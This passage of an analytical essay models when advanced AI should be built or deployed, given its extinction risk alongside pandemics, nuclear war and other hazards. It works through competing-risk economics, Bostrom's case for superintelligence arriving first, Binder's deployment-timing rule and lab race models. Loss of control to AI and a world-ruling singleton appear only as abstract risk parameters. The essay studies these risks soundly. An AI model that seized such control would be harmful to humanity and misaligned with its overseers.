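| Other | 66.7u | 26.7u | 166.7u | 104.2u |
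| Both | 100u | 60u | 1,000u | 937.5u |

At ρ = 1%, the gains from removing AI risk alone and the other dangers alone add up to 36.7u, compared with 60u from removing both. Removing AI risk is worth 10u while the other dangers remain but 33.3u once they are gone, because nothing else is then likely to cut the extra years of survival short. The effect is stronger at a lower discount rate, which gives more weight to later years that society is likely to reach only if both dangers are gone.

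This can reverse the conclusion of the 2015 model, in which it can be worth averting either of two catastrophes but not both. Suppose that removing AI risk costs 20u and removing the other dangers costs 30u. At ρ = 1%, removing only AI risk gains 10u and removing only the other dangers gains 26.7u, so neither project is worthwhile alone. Together they cost 50u and gain 60u, so the best policy is to do both.

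The difference arises because the other catastrophe in the 2015 model leaves people alive but poorer, while extinction leaves nobody to benefit from having avoided the first danger. In the 2015 model, the other catastrophe's arrival rate enters the discount term D with a minus sign. The hazard rate of extinction enters the denominator with a plus sign, which makes the future count for less.

Willingness to pay for both projects can still be less than the sum of the separate amounts, because nobody can give up more than all their consumption. For example, if u = 8 − 1/C, then η = 2 and the value of a life is seven times its consumption at C = 1. At ρ = 1%, society would give up 58% of consumption to remove the AI risk, 74% to remove the other dangers and 81% to remove both. These amounts are large because the assumed hazards are large. Without the other dangers, society would give up 70% to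 remove the AI risk, so background risk lowers willingness to pay in this example.

### Competing causes of death

Health economists study a similar problem, since preventing one disease does little for someone about to die of another. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that evaluators may badly underestimate a programme's benefits if they count only its effect on the disease it targets, because the programme can also change how many people die of other causes.

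An earlier version, *Applying the competing-risks model to multi-cause mortality*, bases the argument on the fact that nobody can die twice. Suppose someone knew that cancer would kill them at 70 and heart disease at 75. Preventing only heart disease would not lengthen their life, while preventing cancer would add five years. They should spend on cancer first, until both diseases would kill them at the same age. If cancer treatment were free, they would have a reason to look after their heart. *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, another working paper from the same project, discusses evidence of such effects from vaccination against neonatal tetanus, an infection of newborns.

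Real people don't know when each disease would kill them. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, shows that this uncertainty undermines the argument for making all causes of death strike at the same time. If each cause has a constant hazard rate, life expectancy is:

1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

With u = 1 and no discounting, the extinction formula gives life expectancy. If two hazards have annual risks of 1% and 0.5%, life expectancy is 67 years. Removing the smaller hazard raises it to 100 years, even though the larger one would usually have struck first. By the same reasoning, AI risk can be worth reducing even if another danger is more likely to cause extinction first.

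Chang also works out how to divide a prevention budget if doubling the spending on a danger halves its hazard rate. Spending on each danger should be proportional to the hazard rate that remains. If one danger's hazard rate would be four times another's at equal spending, it should get twice as much money, and its hazard rate would still be twice the other's. The rule also applies to extinction risks because discounting only adds a constant to the sum of the hazard rates.

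Even when two kinds of prevention reinforce each other, people may not spend more on both, because the money comes out of the same budget as everything else. Chang finds that a cheaper way to prevent one disease raises spending on preventing the others only if the gain in life expectancy from combining them is large enough. Otherwise, one kind of prevention may replace another. A government that reduces nuclear risk has a stronger reason to reduce AI risk, but it may also have less money left to do so.

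### Building AI or never building it

So far AI has been a continuing hazard that society can remove. Suppose instead that building advanced AI carries a one-time extinction risk p, and that AI ends a background hazard of λ a year if humanity survives. Consumption stays the same either way. Never building AI is worth u/(ρ + λ), while building it today is worth (1 − p) · u/ρ. Building is better if:

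p < λ/(ρ + λ)

If λ is 0.1% and ρ is 1%, the largest acceptable risk is 9.1%. If ρ is also 0.1%, it is 50%. A more patient society accepts a larger risk because it gives more weight to the centuries in which the background hazard would otherwise continue. Risk aversion η does not appear in the formula because, in this case, AI adds years of life without making anyone richer.

Toby Ord estimates a 3% risk from engineered pandemics this century, or about 0.03% a year. If AI eliminated only this risk, the largest acceptable risk from AI, p, would be 3% at a discount rate of 1% and 23% at a rate of 0.1%. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at 10%, so building AI would be worthwhile only if the discount rate were below about 0.27%.

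AI might reduce the background hazard without ending it, and it might bring new continuing dangers. If λ₀ is the hazard without AI and λ₁ the post-AI hazard, the largest acceptable risk becomes:

p = (λ₀ − λ₁)/(ρ + λ₀)

With λ₀ at 0.1% a year, this gives:

| Post-AI hazard λ₁ | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.05% | 4.5% | 25% | 45% |
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 5% | 9% |
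| 0.1% or more | None | None | None |

If AI removes only half the hazard, the largest acceptable risk is half what it would be if AI removed all of it. As the discount rate ρ approaches zero, the largest acceptable risk approaches the share of the hazard that AI removes, so even a perfectly patient society should not accept a risk above 50% in exchange for halving the hazard. These thresholds apply only when the alternative is never to build AI. If society could build it later at a lower risk, waiting might be better than building now, even when building now is better than never building.

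### Non-AI risk in the growth models

Most economic work on AI and extinction concentrates on a different benefit, faster growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare 1.75% growth without an AI takeover to much faster growth after one. In their preferred example, growth rises to 30% a year, η is 1.5 and ρ is 3%. A planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage prints 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28%.)

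Growiec and Prettner leave non-AI risk out of these calculations and discuss it as an extension. They point out that if AI does not change the background hazard, the hazard only adds to the discount rate and their results still hold. For example, a constant background hazard of 0.1% a year would leave the acceptable AI risk at about 0.28%. At η = 1, society would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and the same background hazard would lower this only to 87.0%.

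The result is quite different if AI changes the background hazard. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI could lower it by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, or raise it by designing pathogens or helping a nuclear conflict escalate. They don't calculate either effect, because they consider AI risk several orders of magnitude larger than any background hazard that AI could remove. They put humanity's expected lifespan at no less than a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers. They think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred, and that AI without a guarantee of safety would probably cut it to decades.

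Even a small background hazard affects how much AI risk is acceptable, because the benefit from growth is so small in this example. If AI ended a hazard of 0.1% a year, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to 3.5%. Ending Ord's pandemic hazard of 0.03% a year would raise it to 1.3%. If AI instead raised a background hazard from 0.1% to 0.11% a year, the increase would cancel the entire benefit of 30% growth, and no one-time risk would be acceptable.

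The growth benefit is small partly because of how the paper values life. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At η = 1.5, utility is then already at 99.5% of its maximum, and growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with the factor of 7 that Martin and Pindyck take from studies of people's choices. Repeating the calculation with a factor of 7 gives much higher acceptable risks. In the table below, only the figures in the second column come from the paper:

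| Discount rate ρ | Paper's value of life, no background hazard | Paper's value of life, AI ends a 0.1% hazard | Factor of 7, no background hazard | Factor of 7, AI ends a 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.28% | 3.5% | 14% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 33% | 4% | 37% |

The paper's conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe still holds with its own value of life and a 3% discount rate. If AI ends the background hazard, the acceptable risk rises more than tenfold but is still far below the 10% or more that many of the experts cited in the paper expect. At a 0.2% discount rate, the conclusion fails if AI ends a hazard of 0.1% a year. With the lower value of life, the conclusion fails at all three discount rates if AI ends that hazard, and at 3% and 1% it fails even with no background hazard.

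According to Growiec and Prettner, Charles Jones's 2024 paper on growth and existential risk also treats AI as a one-time gamble. In one exercise, Jones lets AI cure diseases and reduce mortality, which Growiec and Prettner regard as equivalent to lowering the background extinction hazard. The algebra is the same. If ρ is 1% and AI halves a death rate of 1% a year, the formula for the post-AI hazard gives an acceptable risk of 25%, before counting any benefit from growth.

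A death rate is not an extinction hazard, however, because society usually continues after people die, and later generations replace them. Growiec and Prettner make a related point when they suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of human extinction, since having children offers some protection against the first but none against the second. Adding the death rate to ρ makes sense for somebody who cares only about people alive today, for whom a cure for ageing might justify a large gamble, but not for a planner who values every future year of human survival. For that planner, the relevant benefit is the reduction in extinction risk from pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, which on most estimates is much smaller than 0.5% a year.

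## Bostrom: building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies

How much AI risk is worth accepting depends heavily on the post-AI hazard λ₁, and the formulas so far assume a value for it. Nick Bostrom has argued since 2003 that λ₁ would be low, because a superintelligence built safely could protect people from most other dangers. If he is right, total risk depends on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive as well as on how fast they do.

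### The argument from order of arrival

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines molecule by molecule and might give armies or terrorists new weapons. He assumed that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks either way. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology. Bostrom concluded that the safest course seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

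Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that, other things equal, it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies. A superintelligence could virtually eliminate the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, though Bostrom considers these risks small over the period that matters. It would also reduce many risks of human origin, especially accidents with new technologies, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and be better at recognising when to take precautions. If it governed the whole world, it could also prevent wars, arms races and other failures of cooperation. Mastering nanotechnology or synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) first would not remove the risk from superintelligence.

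Suppose, for illustration, that the AI transition carries a risk p of 10% and nanotechnology carries a one-time risk b of 5%, which a superintelligence would remove. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first, the total is 10%. Bringing both technologies forward by ten years would leave the total at 14.5% if nanotechnology still came first and the risks stayed the same.

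### More time to solve the control problem

Bostrom also saw an advantage in superintelligence arriving later, because there would be more time to solve what he calls the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this. Civilisation might also improve in other ways in the meantime, though he left readers to judge how much improvement to expect.

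Suppose that p would fall to p′ while humanity was dealing with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology first is then the safer order if:

p′ < (p − b)/(1 − b)

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Risk from nanotechnology, b | Nanotechnology first is safer if AI risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 8% | 2.2% |
| 10% or more | Never safer |

If nanotechnology carries only a 1% risk, lowering AI risk by less than a tenth would be enough to justify delaying superintelligence. But no amount of safety research during the delay can make up for facing nanotechnology without superintelligence's protection if nanotechnology is as dangerous as AI. The case for building superintelligence first is therefore weak unless the other technologies are themselves very dangerous.

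By 2014 Bostrom was more cautious about speed than he had been in 2003. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the chapter, he judged the risk of remaining in the pre-AI world to be low compared with the risk of the AI transition, so he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. Better hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It would also give small and perhaps less careful groups a better chance of building it. Superintelligence can arrive later and still come before the other dangerous technologies, but only if the world delays those technologies even longer.

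In the guide, Kenzi Amodei questions whether the pre-AI risks are so low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but see no sign of any civilisation that has spread through space, so something must stop almost every planet from producing one. If that obstacle, known as the Great Filter, still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably a danger that comes before AI rather than a rogue superintelligence, because a superintelligence that spread through space would be visible too. That would mean a higher b and a stronger case for building superintelligence first. But the obstacle may lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life. Commenters on the guide added that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising space, and that the known dangers don't look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation.

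The order in which different kinds of machine intelligence are developed also matters. Whole brain emulation would copy the structure of a human brain into a computer and run it there. According to the guide, Bostrom thought that developing emulations first would probably make the first transition safer, but that a second transition, to AI not modelled on a brain, might follow. He was unsure whether the total risk would be lower. To use invented figures again, a 5% risk from emulations followed by a 6% risk from AI gives a total risk of 10.7%, slightly more than a 10% risk from a single transition straight to AI.

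### How AI could lower the hazard, and at what cost

Better detection and defence would be the least disruptive way to lower the post-AI hazard. AI could spot a new disease earlier, design a vaccine, or find weaknesses in computer systems before attackers do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects an aligned superintelligence to be able to counter new bioweapons. But the same research often helps attackers, and defence can take longer than attack, since a vaccine must pass clinical trials and reach billions of people. Watching for homemade pathogens also means monitoring laboratories, their suppliers and perhaps ordinary citizens, which reduces privacy and gives governments a tool for repression.

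AI might also help governments cooperate. Bostrom suggests that it could advise leaders on the likely consequences of their decisions and help coordinate efforts to avoid war. It might also check whether each side was keeping an agreement, but both sides would have to trust it and let it see some of their military secrets. Better advice would do little to restrain a leader who expected to gain from a war.

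The most complete protection would come from a single authority that nobody could challenge, which Bostrom calls a singleton. It could ban dangerous research everywhere and end arms races. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". Trying to create such an authority could start a war, because a country that expected to lose its weapons would have a reason to use them first. Nobody could remove a cruel or mistaken authority, and a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

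A singleton would therefore lower the yearly hazard λ₁ but raise the one-time risk. If other dangers pose a 0.1% risk each year, a singleton that ended them for a century would lower total risk only if the risk of creating it was below about 9.5%.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for decentralised ways to reduce the dangers from cyberattacks, nanotechnology and AI. They begin with James Madison's warning that a government able to control the governed must also control itself. Decentralised protection avoids giving one authority permanent power, but it is weaker against dangers that a single reckless group can create. For example, an engineered pandemic can still start in one country that regulates pathogen research badly, even if every other country regulates it well.

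### A century of new technology in a decade

Even an aligned AI might make the world more dangerous for a time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the amount of AI work each unit of computing power can support grows about tenfold. Together these would increase AI research effort about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it does now.

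MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI-driven progress to bring cures and material abundance, but also new bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom likewise predicted in 2003 that superintelligence would speed up progress in every other field. Building superintelligence first might therefore make nanotechnology arrive sooner, and the benefit would depend on whether a superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology more safely.

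Human decisions would not speed up as much as research. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology might also advance unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow, as in drug development. Threats could then outpace treatments, although building a biological weapon also takes laboratory work.

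To see how this affects the argument from order of arrival, suppose that the coming century would bring ten dangerous technologies, each with a one-time risk of 1%, and that the AI transition carries a risk of 10%. These numbers are invented, and the risks are independent:

| When superintelligence arrives | Its effect on the other technologies | Risk from each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| After them | None | 1% | 18.6% |
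| Before them | Removes the danger | 0% | 10.0% |
| Before them | Halves the danger | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Before them | None | 1% | 18.6% |
| Before them | Doubles the danger through haste | 2% | 26.5% |

Compressing the ten technologies into a decade does not by itself change the total risk. The total rises if haste makes each technology riskier, and falls if AI helps people manage each one better. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that human institutions would struggle to keep up with fast progress, but they do not claim that it would be worse overall than ordinary progress.

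Some dangers may also arrive before superintelligence. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He accepts that such systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or help trigger a major war. If death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise than to fall. AI may therefore help attackers some years before it can protect everyone else, which is a serious difficulty for his earlier argument, in which he treated superintelligence as a technology that could arrive before the others.

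Bostrom takes this as a reason to keep any pause at that stage short, because a pause would prolong the world's exposure to AI systems that already exist. The same danger could equally be a reason to stop before anybody builds those systems. His paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers only the interests of people now alive. In a forum version, he says he had planned a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk but set it aside and might never do it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent under present circumstances.

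### Whether the danger would pass

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a period of high risk will give way to lasting safety. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on this assumption. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in every century, humanity will survive nine more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk raises the average to ten. If the risk is 1% in every century, eliminating this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because the later risks remain.

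The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one, eliminating this century's risk raises the average survival time from 900 centuries to 1,000. Anyone who claims such large gains must explain why risk would fall so far and then stay low for thousands of years. Thorstad examined several explanations, including growing wealth and the settlement of other planets, and found them unconvincing.

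Superintelligence is another possible explanation, and it has one advantage over wealth and space settlement, because a system that could detect and stop every dangerous project might keep the hazard low indefinitely. But an authority with that much permanent power is also the kind most likely to become an inescapable tyranny. If its protection were less complete, the remaining risk would add up over time. A post-AI hazard of 0.01% a year, a tenth of the 0.1% used in earlier examples, would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

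Thorstad's objection weakens the argument from order of arrival less than it weakens claims about an enormous future. Bostrom assumes that humanity will face the AI transition sooner or later, so if waiting would not lower p, even a modest reduction in the other risks favours facing AI first. If humanity could instead choose never to build superintelligence, the benefits would have to justify the whole risk p, and a small or temporary fall in the hazard might not be enough.

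### Developing protective AI first

People may be able to influence the order in which AI applications arrive, even if they can't control when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term "differential technological development" for the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes an older precedent in the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

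Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, apply the strategy in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They recommend speeding up AI applications that help people anticipate threats, reach agreements or defend against particular dangers. Developers could do this by collecting the right training data or giving these projects more computing power. Even a small speed-up could matter a great deal if a protective tool then arrived before the threat it was meant to counter. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to start building tools for negotiation and decision-making now, and to remove rules that needlessly prevent governments from using advanced AI. In the example with ten technologies, preparations that cut each one's risk from 2% to 1% would lower the total from 26.5% to 18.6%.

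Scientists often object that trying to steer technology is futile, because if one country stops a line of research, another will continue it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that researchers almost never use this argument against an increase in their own funding, although it would apply equally well. If more money can speed up a discovery, less money can delay it, and a delay may be enough to change the order in which technologies arrive.

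It is harder to know which research to speed up. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grantmaking organisation, recorded in notes from a conversation with Bostrom that basic bacterial engineering and gene synthesis seemed likely to increase existential risk, but that it was hard to tell whether some subfields might reduce it. Funding a promising subfield might also lead other funders to move their money elsewhere, cancelling part of the effect.

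The same general-purpose AI model may serve both defenders and attackers, so giving defenders a head start would require developers to restrict who could use its most dangerous abilities until the defences were in place. Protecting software might take only as long as installing an update. Vaccine factories and disease-monitoring networks would take much longer to build, so work on them would have to begin well before the threat appeared.

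## A model of when to deploy advanced AI while other risks continue

If safety research lowers the transition risk p a little each year, a developer has to decide when another year of research is no longer worth another year of exposure to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. D. Binder modeled this choice in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a 2021 EA Forum post that Bostrom cites in his 2026 paper on timing.

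In the model, a single decision-maker can build a superintelligence at any time and chooses only the date. Until then, humanity faces a background risk of extinction. If the system turns out to be aligned, humanity's future is secure; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The decision-maker wants only to maximise the probability of a secure future, so the model gives no weight to economic growth or the lives of people who die of ordinary causes during the wait. It also leaves out futures worse than extinction and treats all good futures as equally good.

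Binder assumes that anyone who tries to build a superintelligence succeeds. This assumption matters less than it might seem, because an attempt that fails with little loss leaves the decision-maker with the same choice as before.

### Deriving the break-even rate

In Binder's model an aligned superintelligence ends all other dangers. The earlier formula for total risk also allows for dangers that remain afterwards. With a hazard of λ₀ before deployment in year T and λ₁ after it, the logarithm of S, the chance of surviving to year H, is:

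ln S = ln(1 − p) − λ₀T − λ₁(H − T)

Let p′ be the yearly change in p, which is negative while AI is getting safer, and let d = λ₀ − λ₁ be the hazard that AI would remove. One more year of delay changes ln S by −p′/(1 − p) − d. Delay therefore lowers total risk only while

−p′ > d(1 − p)

The left side is the yearly fall in AI risk, and the right side is the break-even rate. The factor 1 − p appears because a pandemic during the delay matters only in futures where the AI would have gone well. The horizon H drops out, so the rule is the same whether someone cares about the next century or the next million years, as long as the horizon extends beyond the deployment date. If AI would make the world more dangerous after deployment, d is negative, and delay lowers total risk even if p never falls.

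With d at 0.1% a year, raising p from 10% to 50% lowers the break-even rate from 0.09 to 0.05 percentage points a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) suggests that delay tends to lower total risk when AI risk is high relative to the sum of other risks. The rule supports this if safety research removes a steady fraction of p each year, because a high p then falls by more points. If p is not falling, the rule gives no reason to wait, even when p is 50%.

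### How long to wait

Suppose that p starts at 10% and falls continuously at a rate k of 0.1, or about a tenth of itself each year. The yearly fall is then kp, and waiting stops being worthwhile when kp = d(1 − p), which gives:

p* = d/(k + d)

If AI removes a hazard of 0.1% a year, p* is about 1%, and AI risk takes 23 years to fall that far. If the hazard is 1% a year, p* is about 9%, and the wait is just under one year. The following table assumes that AI leaves no hazard behind, so that the totals are easy to compare:

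| Years before deployment | AI risk p by then | Total risk if d = 0.1% | Total risk if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.95% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 4.6% | 12.8% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 9.5% | 63.2% |

At the lower hazard, the exact deployment date matters little, because deploying eight years too early or twelve years too late adds less than half a percentage point to the total risk. At the higher hazard, even the best possible delay barely reduces the total risk, and a ten-year delay clearly increases it.

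Binder's example also uses a background hazard of 0.1% and a 10% yearly improvement in safety. Binder calls any such estimate very speculative, but was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The gamble can be rational in the model because humanity remains exposed to the background hazard if it refuses.

If deploying advanced AI today gives humanity a 90% chance of survival, waiting until it is perfectly safe can improve those odds only if humanity has at least a 90% chance of surviving the wait. This limits the useful delay to about 105 years if the other risks total 0.1% a year, and to about 10.5 years if they total 1%.

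Binder also concludes that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually deploy a superintelligence however dangerous it is, since extinction is otherwise certain. But in the earlier example, where the hazard halves every century, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving for good without AI, so deploying a system with a 30% risk that nobody could reduce would be a mistake.

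### When safety work stalls

The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the fall in p. If p stops falling and nobody expects it to start again, every further year only adds background risk, and the best date is now (or never, if AI would not reduce the other hazards). The speed of progress therefore affects the best delay in an odd way. With p at 10% and d at 0.1% a year:

| Rate of safety progress, k | AI risk at deployment | Best delay |
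|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 8 years |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 37 years |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 10 years |
| 0.009 or less | 10% | None |

A developer may stop early because fast progress has already made the system safe, or because progress is so slow that waiting longer to make it safer would be pointless.

Research may also be unable to remove some of the risk from AI. If 4 of the 10 percentage points came from problems that research could not solve, and the other 6 fell at the same rate of 0.1, it would be best to deploy after about 18 years, when the risk from AI would be 5%. The total risk would be 6.7%, about twice what it would be if research could reduce all 10 points.

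The rule can give the wrong answer when progress stalls only temporarily. Binder notes that it is local, meaning that it compares deploying now with deploying slightly later, and can miss a large improvement further off. Suppose that p stays at 10% for ten years and then a new technique halves it. Under the rule, the developer should deploy at once, because p is not falling. But at a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting for the technique lowers total risk from 10% to 6%. At 1% a year, waiting raises total risk to 14%. Waiting is worthwhile if the hazard is below about 0.54% a year and the technique arrives on time. A developer whose research has stalled therefore needs a forecast of future progress as well as a measurement of the current rate.

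### Selfish deployers

Binder's decision-maker cares about humanity as a whole, but most real actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals. Many more things can destroy a government than can destroy humanity, so a government that feared nuclear attack would put a higher background hazard into the rule and accept a larger AI risk. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the background hazard also includes ordinary death, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper.

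If a government puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year and believes that a superintelligence would end that danger, it will deploy once p falls to about 9%. Suppose that humanity's background hazard is only 0.1% a year. Starting from a p of 10%, the government then deploys after a year and exposes everybody to a total risk of 9.1%, nearly three times the 3.3% possible by waiting longer. This can happen even if nobody in the government is reckless or misinformed. Ambition and fear of a rival could raise the accepted risk further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

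Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could raise existential risk, much as drivers may go faster when their cars have better brakes. The technique might lower p enough for a selfish actor to deploy, but not enough for deployment to be good for humanity.

However, a new technique that brings deployment forward raises total risk only if waiting could have led to something better. Suppose that p is 15% and falling at a rate of 0.1, and that the government will deploy when p reaches 9.1%. Without the technique, it deploys after five years, and humanity's total risk is 9.5%. If the technique cuts p to 8% today, the government deploys immediately and the total is 8%, so humanity is safer despite the earlier deployment. But those five years might have brought something better, such as an enforceable agreement to wait until p was 1%, which would lower the total to 3.6%. In this example,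 publishing the technique raises total risk if the chance of such an agreement within the five years was more than about one in four.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder version of the effect in a model of three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much computing power to spend on making its systems more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. In an illustrative scenario, the race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%, but the labs speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried in the same scenario, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, so on these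 figures better safety techniques are still well worth spreading.

### When a rival may deploy first

Binder's decision-maker can wait without losing control of the date. Suppose instead that each year there is a chance c that a rival deploys first, and that the rival's system has a risk q of causing a catastrophe. If that happens, humanity's chance of surviving the transition changes from 1 − p to 1 − q. Delay now lowers total risk only while

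−p′ > d(1 − p) + c(q − p)

With d at 0.1% a year, k at 0.1 and p starting at 10%, a developer with no rival should wait 23 years, until p has fallen to 1%. If there is a 5% chance each year that a rival deploys a system with a constant 20% risk, the best wait falls to about three years, when p is 7.3%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the developer should deploy immediately.

The extra term is zero if the rival's system is equally safe, and it favours waiting if the rival's system is safer. The possibility of being overtaken is therefore a safety reason to hurry only if a developer believes the rival's system is more dangerous, and each side may believe this of the other. Two developers whose systems both carry a 10% risk could each rush to deploy because each thought the other's risk was 20%.

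Companies also have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with safety. In Gan's model, labs discount the future and compete for a commercial prize that is easier to win by arriving early. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative risk before a lab accepts it:

| Who decides | Required reduction in cumulative risk per month of delay |
|---|---|
| All labs under a common rule | 0.25 percentage points |
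| A lab on its own, with no prize for speed | 0.75 percentage points |
| A lab on its own, racing for the prize | 8.3 percentage points |

Discounting accounts for the first quarter of a point of the requirement. The requirement triples when three labs decide separately, because each counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds. The prize for speed accounts for the rest. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. Without the prize, the labs take 55 months with a 12% risk.

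Gan's model does not include other catastrophes. In the formula for the common rule, a background hazard that AI would end acts like extra discounting, so even a hazard of 1% a year would raise the requirement only from 0.25 to 0.33 points a month. The pressure from the prize is about ninety times as large as this increase. If Gan's figures are even roughly right, companies will deploy much too early mainly because they are competing, and a better estimate of pandemic or nuclear risk would hardly change what they do.

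When one lab in Gan's model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than if the same rule bound every lab.

Selfish rivals may restrain themselves if a disaster would ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible. When the hazard is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either keep racing or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, restraint can last but unconditional racing cannot. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, which is the opposite of Binder's worry. Secrecy makes restraint harder to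 sustain, because a firm that hides its latest systems can build up a lead before its rival responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the opponent will accelerate regardless, and reaches a bleaker conclusion. A player who waits will either be dominated by a successful rival or suffer the same global disaster, so making the disaster worse doesn't deter anyone from deploying. The two papers differ on whether one side's restraint makes the other side slow down. If it does, waiting reduces the chance c of being overtaken. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers two firms that would each stop if and only if the other did. When neither can monitor the other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out hoping the other will stop first.

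### When the approach of AI raises the background hazard

Fear of a rival's superintelligence could start a war or lead a state to sabotage the rival's data centres. How this danger affects the best time to deploy depends on what would end it. If the two years before deployment are tense whenever it happens, and each adds a 1% risk of catastrophe, delay only postpones those years. They raise total risk by almost two percentage points but don't change the best time to deploy.

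The danger may instead last for as long as the world has powerful AI without the protection of a superintelligence. Suppose p is 5%, safety improves at the usual rate of 0.1, and AI systems already in use have raised the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% a year. Deploying at once gives a total risk of 5%. Waiting 16 years for p to reach 1% raises the total to nearly 16%, because the extra background risk far outweighs the improvement in safety. If developers had waited the same 16 years before building the dangerous systems, then moved quickly to superintelligence, the total would have been 2.6%.

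That comparison assumes that safety research goes equally well at either stage. Researchers may learn much faster once they can study the actual system, as Bostrom expects. If p then fell at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a pause of just under two years would lower the total from 5% to 3.8%, even at the higher hazard.

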